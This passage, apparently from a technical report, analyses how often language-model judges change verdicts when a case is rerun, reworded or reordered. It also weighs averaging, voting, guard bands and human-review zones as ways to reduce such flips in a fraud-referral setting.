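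A larger caseload makes the referral rate steadier but doesn't make any single decision more repeatable. With 100 times as many files, the agency would have 100 times as many flips but only about ten times the net change in referrals. So a stable referral rate from month to month is almost no guide to how many people would get a different decision on a rerun.

Rankings based on averages can be stable too, if the gaps between competitors are large enough. When Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge ten times, the models in the top three or top five never changed, even though about one verdict in twenty differed between any two runs. With the two noisier Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs. Yorke ranked GPT-4.1 mini against 27 other models using each of the three default runs, and it came 11th, 7th and 11th, because several nearby models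 scored within about two points of it.

This cancellation depends on errors being independent across cases. If the provider updates the model between runs, many scores may shift in the same direction and move the average with them.

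## How often do language models change a verdict when a case is reworded or reordered?

Published flip rates for rewording and reordering range from about 1 percent to 74 percent. As with reruns, the share of close cases and the way researchers count flips explain much of this spread, but so does the kind of change they made.

### How much does rewording add to rerun noise?

Chandak and colleagues measured both on the same 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, such as an involuntary psychiatric hold or discharge. They picked out the phrases in each case that bear on a medical value, such as respect for the patient's wishes. They generated ten paraphrases of each phrase at five levels, changing from 20 to 100 percent of the words, and left the rest of the case alone. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every version ten times at temperature 1.

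With the original text, 3 percent of runs departed from the model's majority recommendation for the case. With a reworded phrase, the average stayed below 9 percent at all five levels. Reversing the meaning, so that a patient who had wanted one treatment now preferred the other, raised the average to 23 percent.

The paper reports that the rewording rates are statistically indistinguishable from the rerun rate (p = 0.58). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test compares ranks rather than averages. Models gave the same recommendation every time on most cases, so most versions have a change rate of zero and tie in rank. A few cases with large changes can therefore double or triple the average without much effect on the ranks.

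Part of any gap between the flip rates for rewording and reruns comes from the method. The ten reruns were compared with their own majority, which makes them look steadier than they are. Correcting for this could raise a rerun flip rate of 3 percent to about 4.5 percent. If the true average for rewording is close to 9 percent, the rest of the gap is a real effect, and by the rule that squares of flip rates add, wording alone would flip about 8 percent of recommendations. The results are therefore consistent with anything from no wording effect to one considerably larger than rerun noise.

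Rhodes had four models sort single conditions from laws and company rules into those that a fixed computer check could settle ("logs are retained for twenty-four months") and those that need judgment ("the disclosure is adequate"). At temperature zero, the three models whose versions had not changed gave the same label 97 to 99 percent of the time when Rhodes reran them months later. Rewriting the instructions as a procedure instead of a definition, while keeping the same criterion, changed 6.6 to 16.3 percent of labels, depending on the model. Because reruns changed so few labels, most of these changes come from the wording.

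*JEV-as-a-Judge* reports a similar result from a smaller test. The decision model Jev changed none of its verdicts in 96 repeated requests, but changed four of 48 when the researchers paraphrased the grading rubric. With so few cases, the true rate of changed verdicts under paraphrasing could be anywhere from 2 to 20 percent.

### Does confidence predict which verdicts flip?

If flips happen when a score crosses a cutoff, they should be most common where the model was nearly undecided. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested this on 861 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, with about five rewordings of each. They read the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as its first word instead of having it write a reply, so random sampling could not cause flips. A question counted as flipped if any rewording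 changed the answer.

The base model, MedGemma-4B, flipped on 74 percent of the questions. A version trained further on 2,000 X-ray questions to make it both accurate and consistent flipped on 13 percent (114 questions). Its accuracy was 91 percent, compared with 79 percent for the base model.

The measure of uncertainty was the entropy of a single answer,

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability of "Yes". Entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and falls toward zero as either answer becomes certain, so it ranks the questions exactly as their distance from the cutoff does. In the adapted model, a randomly chosen question that flipped had higher entropy than a randomly chosen stable one 82 percent of the time. The paper's figures also imply that the least certain fifth of the questions flipped about 38 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for the rest. Five separately trained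 versions of the model gave similar results, as did an adapted version of a second model, LLaVA-RAD.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* shows the same pattern for answer order. Jev compared 1,850 pairs of answers in both orders. The table groups the pairs by the probability Jev assigned to its first verdict. The last column is a bell-curve prediction, which assumes that the change in probability from swapping the answers has a standard deviation of 0.18.

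| Probability of the first verdict | Verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped | Bell-curve prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 46% | 39% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 22% | 21% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 or above | 0.2% (3 of 1,293) | 0.3–0.7% |

The value 0.18 was chosen to fit, but that single number reproduces five rates fairly well. The real rates fall faster at high confidence, as they would if probabilities close to 1 moved less than those in the middle. The rates show no sign of the occasional large errors that seemed to affect GPT-4.1 in Yorke's reruns.

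All 23 of GPT-6 Astra's order flips were on pairs where it had given its verdict a probability below 0.9. Other judges' confidence was less informative, with 52 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's flips, 64 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's and 70 percent of Qwen3.5's coming at 0.9 or above. These high-confidence flips don't prove that the judges reversed clear verdicts, because the models stated the probabilities in their replies, and stated confidence can be a poor measure of distance from the cutoff. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, habitually gave 100 in Dai and Wang's tests.

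A measure of closeness that doesn't depend on the judge avoids this problem. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models compare answers to 650 questions in both orders. In the easy set, six models of very different ability had written the answers to each question. In the hard set, one model had written all six, so their quality was much more alike. Every judge was less consistent on the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two verdicts conflicted on 7 percent of the easy pairs and 25 percent of the hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat's on 14 and 44 percent. (These figures include moves into and out of ties, as well as ordinary rerun noise.)

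Under the first-order rule, if the hard set just has more pairs close to the cutoff, every judge's rate should rise by about the same factor, however noisy the judge is. For ten of the 13 models, the factor was between 2.9 and 3.5. The other three were among the four least consistent on the easy set, and their rates rose by factors of only 1.7 to 2.6. The rule overestimates flips when noise is large compared with the spread of cases, so smaller factors for the noisiest judges are unsurprising.

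People showed the pattern too. Twenty graduate students judged a sample of the same material, with different students seeing each order, and their verdicts conflicted on 14.5 percent of the easy pairs and 33 percent of the hard ones.

Together these results are good evidence that distance from the cutoff matters for rewording and reordering as well as reruns. They are weaker evidence about the exact shape of the relationship. Sadanandan and Behzadan, for example, do not claim that the chance of a flip rises steadily with entropy.

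### Stable under one change but not another

Rhodes compared borderline conditions with clear ones under two kinds of rewording. For the first, a language model that was not being tested wrote paraphrases and checked that they meant the same as the original. For the second, a program wrapped each condition in fixed, neutral phrases, so a paraphrasing model could not have changed the meaning. The table gives the share of conditions on which each model changed its label at least once.

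| Model | Paraphrases: borderline | Paraphrases: clear | Templates: borderline | Templates: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

Borderline conditions flipped more often in seven of the eight comparisons, but the difference was clear in only four. The exception was Llama under templates, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

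This is a weaker test of distance than the X-ray study, because "borderline" here means that the four models disagreed about the label. They can disagree about a condition that one of them labels easily. On the regulatory texts, for instance, GPT-4o labeled only 41 of 231 conditions as ones a fixed check could settle, while Llama labeled 145 that way. Many of the conditions they disagreed about may have been far from GPT-4o's cutoff.

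That may explain why GPT-4o was the steadiest model under paraphrase and the least steady under templates. Paraphrases raise scores on some conditions and lower them on others, and most of these changes may have been too small to move a score across GPT-4o's cutoff. A template puts the same words around every condition, so it could shift all the scores in one direction and move many of them across the cutoff. Rhodes likewise attributes GPT-4o's apparent steadiness to the fact that it nearly always answered "judgment", a pattern that did not hold under the templates. If this explanation is right, most of the template flips should be in the same direction, which could be checked using the saved labels.

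*JEV-as-a-Judge* used the benchmark JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs of answers. When shown each pair in both orders, GPT-4.1 mini chose whichever answer came first on 83 pairs and whichever came second on 16, so most of its order flips come from a general bias toward the first answer. Jev chose whichever came first on 14 pairs and whichever came second on 25, a split that could easily be chance. Its verdicts also depend on order, but mainly in ways that differ from pair to pair.

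A model's sensitivity to wording depends on how the text is changed, so no single figure can describe it. When models are ranked by how often their verdicts flip on borderline conditions, GPT-4o comes first with paraphrases and last with templates. An agency should therefore test the changes its own files undergo. It should test paraphrases if several caseworkers write the summaries, or put the same files into the old and new layouts if it is about to redesign its forms.

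### Why the rates differ so much

The published figures measure different things, so the last column of this table estimates how often two versions of the same case would receive different verdicts.

| Study and judge | What changed | Published result | Two versions disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues, three models | One phrase in a clinical case | Under 9% of runs depart from the majority | under 12% |
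| Rhodes, four models | Form of the instructions | 6.6–16.3% of labels changed | 6.6–16.3% |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan, base model | X-ray question | 74% changed in about five rewordings | 25–44% |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan, adapted model | X-ray question | 13% changed in about five rewordings | 4–8% |
| *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev | Order of ordinary answer pairs | 3.7% changed | 3.7% |
| *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev | Order of difficult answer pairs | 11.1% changed | 11.1% |
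| *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-6 Astra | Order of difficult answer pairs | 0.9% changed | 0.9% |
| Feng, Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Order of similar answers, ties allowed | 25% inconsistent | 25% |

The ranges for the X-ray questions come from counting pairs of versions. Each question had six versions, the original and five rewordings. If the answer changed at all, the six answers split somewhere between 5–1 and 3–3, so between 33 and 60 percent of the pairs disagree. Rhodes's 44 percent for templates also counts any change across several versions, so it would shrink in the same way if converted to a share of pairs.

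Even when measured the same way, the rate of changed verdicts varies widely between models. Extra training cut MedGemma's rate by more than two-thirds. On the same difficult pairs, swapping the order of the answers changed 0.9 percent of GPT-6 Astra's verdicts, 11 percent of Jev's and 28 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's.

Cases that are hard for people may be easy for a model, which probably explains the low rates in the clinical study. In 24 of the study's 50 dilemmas, neither recommendation got more than 70 percent of the votes from a panel of 25 physicians. Yet most of the 12 models in the main experiment nearly always repeated their own recommendation. The correlation between how divided the physicians were and how much a model varied was −0.005 on average. Few of the cases were close to the models' own cutoffs.

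The changes also differed in size. Chandak and colleagues replaced one phrase in a paragraph of clinical detail, whereas Rhodes's conditions are often a single sentence, so a few added words make up a much larger share of the input. Within the clinical study, replacing more words had little effect, and the intensity of the paraphrase explained less than 0.3 percent of the variance in flip rates. Reversing the meaning had a much larger effect, so the number of changed words is a poor predictor of how far the score moves.

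### Noise or a difference in emphasis?

Two sentences can state the same fact but imply different things. Suppose one version of a fraud file says "the supplier could not produce a delivery note" and another says "the file contains no delivery note". A reviewer might accept these as equivalent, but the first implies that somebody asked the supplier. An investigator could reasonably put the chance of fraud two percentage points higher after reading the first version. If the file would otherwise score 49, that increase is enough to change the verdict from clearance to referral without any error in the model's judgment.

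The other reading is that the model responds to features that have no bearing on the case. Reruns alone can't show which reading is correct. If the file scores 51 with one sentence and 49 with the other on every run, the difference isn't rerun noise, but it could still come from an arbitrary response to the word "supplier".

The best evidence of judgment noise comes from changes that carry no information. The order of two answers has no bearing on which is better, so verdict flips caused by reordering cannot be a response to emphasis. Neutral templates carry almost no information either, and GPT-4o gave contradictory verdicts on 44 percent of the borderline conditions when Rhodes used them. Differences in emphasis seem unlikely to justify that.

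Another approach is to remove rewordings that might change the meaning and count the remaining flips. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this using labels that rules had assigned before any model answered. The rules pick out rewordings that change the correct answer from yes to no, such as "Can you rule out an effusion?" for "Is an effusion present?" Removing all of these left 104 of the 114 flipped questions. Subtler differences in emphasis could remain, because clinicians had individually reviewed rewordings for only 28 of the 861 questions.

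The adapted model's flip rate was probably low partly because the model ignored what the question asked. The rules had marked 857 rewordings, a fifth of the total, as reversing the question. With about five rewordings per question, these must have been spread over far more than ten questions. If they really reversed the question, a model that interpreted them correctly would have changed its answer on most of them, but the adapted model seems to have mostly ignored the reversal. The problem is clearer in LLaVA-RAD before adaptation, which rarely flipped because it answered "yes" to 90 percent of the X-ray questions, but was of little use to a doctor.

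Rhodes considers whether unstable labels reflect appropriate humility about hard cases and concludes that they are a defect. Some of the supporting evidence is weak. Rhodes notes that the models gave confident labels without hedging, but the instructions had forbidden hedging. The errors were concentrated among contested conditions, but noise near a cutoff and a sensible response to ambiguous text would both produce that pattern. The flips between templates are much stronger evidence. Rhodes concedes that some conditions have no correct label. A flip on one of those isn't an error, but the label people rely on still depends on incidental wording.

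Some of the instability may come from a model applying different standards each time. Feng, Wang and colleagues had models write grading criteria once for each question and reuse them for every pair of answers. This cut inconsistency between the two orders by 16 percent, but most of the flips remained even with the criteria fixed.

The fraud agency could test which explanation is right by giving each version of a file to several investigators, with each investigator seeing only one version. If their estimates shift in the same direction as the model's and by a similar amount, the wording probably conveys a real difference, and the agency should decide which version describes the facts more accurately. If the model's estimate shifts by 15 points and the investigators' estimates don't shift, the shift is an error in the model's estimate. The agency needs recorded scores for this comparison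 because a reasonable shift of two points and an unreasonable one of 15 can produce the same flip.

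## How far do averaging and a referral zone reduce flips, and what do they cost?

An agency can reduce flips by averaging several scores for each file, or by having people review the files that score close to the cutoff. Averaging K independent scores divides the noise by √K, because the errors partly cancel. By the first-order rule, the flip rate falls by about the same factor, so halving it takes about four times as many scores per file.

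With 5 points of noise and 200 files per point around the cutoff, the fraud agency's flip rate is 11.3 percent with one run per file, 5.6 percent with four, and 2.8 percent with sixteen. Going from one run to four adds 30,000 calls and prevents about 560 flips, or 53 calls per flip prevented. Going from four to sixteen adds another 120,000 calls and prevents about 280 more flips, or 425 calls per flip prevented.

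*Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) confirms the √K rule for one image. The researchers had a language model score it 5,000 times, drew random subsets of K scores for increasing K, and found that the scatter of the average fell roughly as 1/√K. They chose 50 runs because the curve is nearly flat by then. But 200 runs would halve the scatter, and whether that matters depends on how close the case is to a cutoff.

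Most files don't need the extra runs. Suppose the agency runs every file once, then averages four fresh runs for the files that first scored between 40 and 60. If files are evenly spread over that range, this takes 26,000 calls instead of the 40,000 needed to run every file four times, and the flip rate is about the same, at 5.5 percent. The shortcut depends on the noise following a bell curve, because it misses flips caused by rare large errors.

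### Reruns or rewordings?

Averaging reruns of one wording reduces only run noise. The table is for a caseload with a reliability of 0.90, a cutoff at the median, and noise variance split equally between runs and case-specific wording effects. It shows how often two averages lead to opposite decisions when the second uses newly written wordings.

| Scores averaged | Opposite decisions |
|---|---|
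| One run | 14.4% |
| Four runs of one wording | 11.5% |
| Unlimited runs of one wording | 10.4% |
| One run of each of four wordings | 7.4% |
| One run of each of sixteen wordings | 3.7% |

When the variance of the expected scores is 0.90 and wording and run-to-run noise each add 0.05, averaging four runs of one wording leaves a noise variance of 0.05 + 0.05/4, or 0.0625, because only the run-to-run noise averages out. Averaging one run of each of four wordings reduces both kinds of noise and leaves 0.10/4, or 0.025.

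An agency that always uses the same wording could overestimate how much averaging reduces flips. If it reran its decisions, 10.1 percent would flip with single scores and 5.1 percent with averages of four, a drop of about half. Across different wordings, the flip rate would fall by only a fifth.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou and Wen (2026) measured a similar limit for benchmark scores. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two prompts. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the margin of error by only 14 percent, because most of the variance came from the choice of problems. The largest reduction for any model was 23 percent.

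They also derive the number of runs per problem that gives the most precision for the money. With wordings in place of problems, it is

runs per wording = √[(run variance × cost of a wording) / (wording variance × cost of a run)]

Suppose a new wording costs $100 to write and check, and a run costs one cent. Spread over 10,000 files, the wording also costs one cent per file, so with equal variances the agency should run each wording once. With only 100 files, the wording would cost a dollar per file, and the agency should run each wording ten times.

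### Averaging scores or counting votes

Instead of averaging scores, an agency can take the majority of several decisions. A vote treats a score of 51 the same as a score of 90, so it discards information. The table compares the two methods for the fraud model, assuming bell-curve noise that is independent between runs.

| Runs per file | Flip rate, average score | Flip rate, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
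| 1 | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 11 | 3.4% | 4.2% |

With many runs, voting needs about 57 percent more of them to match averaging.

Voting works better than averaging when a model makes occasional large errors. Suppose a file scores 65 in 19 runs out of 20 and 5 in the other. A single run wrongly clears it 5 percent of the time. If the agency averages three runs, one score of 5 pulls the average down to 45, so the agency wrongly clears the file 14 percent of the time. A majority vote wrongly clears it only 0.7 percent of the time. Taking the median of the three scores gives the same decisions as the vote and also gives the agency a score.

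Neither method reduces flips much in the closest cases. If a file's expected score is 50.5, the fraud model refers it in 54 percent of runs. The agency would have to average 271 runs to refer it 95 percent of the time.

Yagubyan found the same difficulty with votes. On average, three trials were enough to match the majority of 50 about 90 percent of the time. But on the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90 percent took 15 trials, and even 50 were not enough for 95 percent. (The paper's abstract attaches the figure of 15 trials to the 95 percent target, but its detailed results give it for 90 percent.)

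Some models allow a kind of averaging that takes less computation. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models score answers from 1 to 9 and read off the probability of each score. They compared the probability-weighted average score with the most likely score. Across all their tests, which included direct comparisons of answers, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers separately and without written reasoning, averaging raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84 to 88 percent. One reason is that two answers often had the same most likely score but slightly different averages.

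This needs only one call, but it may not replace reruns. When GPT-4o reasoned before scoring, the spread of its probabilities shrank by more than half. Those probabilities measure only how much the score could vary after one line of reasoning, and another run might follow a different line.

### Fixing the seed or the wording

An agency could also fix the random seed and the wording, so that every rerun repeats the first answer. The flip rate would then be zero, but about 800 of the 10,000 files would still get a different decision from the one their expected score would give, and a rerun on appeal would repeat the error.

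In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 simple statistical models to predict whether defendants would reoffend, each on a different random sample of the same data. All 100 made the same prediction for one person but were split on another. Using only one of these models would hide that disagreement, because it would always give the second person the same prediction, even though that prediction depends on which sample the developer happened to draw. In a larger test with 101 models of another type, the predictions for nearly a quarter of the people were essentially coin tosses.

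A fixed wording has the same problem. Yagubyan gave two judges ten questions with two equivalent sets of instructions, 20 times each, and the majority verdict differed between the sets in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. Some of those majorities were probably close enough to change on a rerun with the same instructions. But an agency that used only one set would never see that any of these verdicts depended on the wording.

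The seed and settings are worth saving because an auditor may need to reproduce a decision. But fixed settings do not guarantee identical output, as the reruns at temperature zero showed.

### Guard bands

Metrologists often accept that some results will be uncertain and decide which error they would rather make. According to the OIML guide, moving the cutoff away from the limit makes one error rarer and the other more common. The guide calls the gap between the cutoff and the limit a guard band.

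In the guide's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 percent. The police want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. On a bell curve, 99.9 percent of the values lie above the point 3.09 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest reading that justifies a ticket is

100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09) ≈ 107 km/h

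The price is that many speeding drivers go free. A driver doing 105 gets a ticket only about 17 percent of the time.

The guard band also moves the flips to the new cutoff instead of removing them. A driver doing exactly 107 gets a ticket about half the time, but was certainly speeding, so that flip doesn't harm an innocent driver. For the same 99.9 percent assurance, the fraud agency would have to raise its cutoff from 50 to about 65. If files were as concentrated around 65 as they are around 50, just as many decisions would flip as before. The agency would also clear most of the 3,000 files with expected scores between 50 and 65.

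Another of the guide's examples includes a second test. The steroid nandrolone occurs naturally in some farm animals, so the authorities allow up to 2.00 micrograms per liter. A laboratory whose measurements have a standard deviation of 0.20 treats a sample as suspect only if it measures 2.37 or more, so that the laboratory can be 95 percent sure the sample exceeds the limit. A suspect sample then goes through a confirmation procedure, so the screening result is not final.

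### A referral zone on both sides

A referral zone extends this idea to both sides of the cutoff. Suppose the fraud agency clears files that score below 45 and sends files above 55 to an investigator, as before. Files in between go to a caseworker, who reviews them and decides. The zone extends one noise standard deviation on each side of the cutoff.

With the referral zone, two runs reach opposite decisions without review only if one score is below 45 and the other is above 55. The scores must therefore differ by more than 10 points, and only the excess over 10 counts toward the window of files at risk. For bell-curve noise, that excess averages 0.10σ, compared with an average gap of 1.13σ without the zone. Direct reversals therefore fall by about 91 percent, from 11.3 to 1.0 percent of files.

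The caseworkers have to review 2,000 of the 10,000 files. In the example with a reliability of 0.90 and a cutoff at the median, direct reversals drop from 14.4 percent to about 1.3 percent, but about a quarter of all cases need review.

Each edge of the zone is also a cutoff, so cases near it can flip too. In that case, a second run would move about 26 percent of cases between cleared, reviewed and referred. Most of these changes are less serious than a reversal, because a review is not an accusation, but they do affect who gets reviewed.

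The flip rate for final decisions depends on how noisy the caseworkers' judgments are. If they judge each file with as much noise as the model, around the same expected score, the rate falls only from 11.3 to 8.7 percent. If they always reach the decision the expected score would give, it falls to 3.0 percent. Some flips remain because the model sometimes scores a file beyond the far edge of the zone, and nobody reviews it.

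| Procedure | Final decisions that flip | Model calls | Files reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 11.3% | 10,000 | 0 |
| Average of four runs | 5.6% | 40,000 | 0 |
| Four more runs for files scoring 40–60 | 5.5% | 26,000 | 0 |
| Zone from 45 to 55, reviewers as noisy as the model | 8.7% | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Zone from 45 to 55, reviewers without noise | 3.0% | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Averaging can also shrink the referral zone. The average of four runs has 2.5 points of noise, so a zone from 47.5 to 52.5 cuts the new, lower flip rate by the same 91 percent. The zone contains 1,000 files instead of 2,000, and direct reversals fall to about 0.5 percent. This saves money only if 30,000 model calls cost less than 1,000 reviews.

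Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, build a similar zone from votes. They train several models from different random starting points, take a vote, and give no answer if a statistical test can't rule out a tie. With ten models and the usual 5 percent significance level, at least nine must agree. On seven datasets, no two groups of ten models gave conflicting answers, and in most cases the groups declined to answer on 1 to 5 percent of the points.

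Black and colleagues also prove that two such groups disagree on at most 2(α + β) of cases, where α is the significance level and β limits the share left unanswered. The bound includes β because one group may answer a case that the other leaves open, just as a file can cross the edge of the referral zone. The bound is loose, allowing disagreement on up to 16 percent of cases when α is 5 percent and β is 3 percent.

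The share of cases that fall in the referral zone varies greatly with the caseload. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested a rule that accepts the verdict of Jev, a decision model, if its probability, averaged over both orders of the answers, is at least 0.9, and otherwise refers the pair to GPT-6 Astra. The rule referred 25 percent of ordinary answer pairs and 65 percent of difficult ones. On the ordinary pairs, it was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone (93.7 against 92.4 percent) and cost 27 percent as much. On the difficult pairs, it was about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra alone but saved only a third of the fee.

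The rule would work less well for a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often flips at high stated confidence. An agency should therefore check where its own model's flips occur before relying on a referral zone.

### Do flips near the cutoff matter?

As the example of the 20 percent cutoff showed, a flip between two almost equally good decisions costs an agency little. The economists Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, make this precise. Let V be the true value of a case and c the cutoff, and suppose that selecting the case brings a net benefit of V − c. They prove that the loss from noise is

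loss = E[|V − c| × 1{noise changes the decision}]

The last factor is 1 if the noisy decision differs from the noise-free one, and 0 otherwise. The loss from each mistake is therefore the distance between the case's true value and the cutoff. The result holds for any distribution of values and errors. Lu and Smits also show that scaling up the noise never reduces the loss, because making an error larger can cause a new mistake but can't correct an existing one.

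Suppose the expected score is the true value, and each point above 50 adds one unit to the net benefit of an investigation. The fraud model misclassifies about 800 files and loses an average of 3.1 units on each, for a total loss of about 2,500 units. With a flat density f and bell-curve noise, the average loss over all files is fσ²/2. This loss is proportional to the variance of the noise, while the flip rate is proportional to the standard deviation. Averaging four runs therefore halves the number of flips but cuts the loss by three-quarters, to 625 units, since the remaining flips are also closer to the cutoff.

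Lu and Smits also find that more noise can raise the average value of the cases selected. Suppose true exam scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and 85 percent of candidates would pass without noise. Adding independent noise of 7.2 points lowers the pass rate to 80 percent and raises the average true score of those who pass from 62.7 to 62.8. The average rises because noise makes more candidates fail wrongly than pass wrongly, and many of those who wrongly fail have true scores only just above the pass mark. The exam is still worse at selecting candidates, because the loss has grown.

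Independent bell-curve noise can raise the average quality of the cases selected only if more than about 80 percent would be selected without noise. If the number of places is fixed, noise can never raise the average. But an examiner who compared two marking systems at a fixed, lenient pass mark by the quality of those who passed could choose the noisier one.

The formula assumes that the net benefit of selection changes gradually and is zero at the cutoff. This may describe the agency's budget fairly well, but the person under investigation faces the same large consequence whether the file scored 51 or 80. Similarly, a student who fails an exam by one mark has to retake it, just like one who fails by ten. Including these harms in the net benefit only moves the cutoff to a point where a flip again causes no net loss. The formula still leaves out the unfairness of accusing one of two people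 with equivalent files and clearing the other.

Even without noise, any cutoff separates nearly identical cases, so a file at 49.9 is cleared and one at 50.1 is investigated. With noise, identical cases can also be treated differently, and a weaker case can be investigated while a stronger one is cleared. Cooper and colleagues add that arbitrary decisions become discriminatory if they fall more heavily on some groups than on others. In one of their datasets, predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

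An agency that accepts this objection can add a fixed penalty for every misclassified file. If the penalty is 10 units, the total loss with one run per file is about 10,500 units, including 8,000 from the penalty. Averaging four runs reduces the total to about 4,600 units, including 4,000 from the penalty. The total penalty shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so an agency that takes unequal treatment seriously has reason to keep paying for more runs or better reviewers even when the remaining mistakes cost its budget very little.
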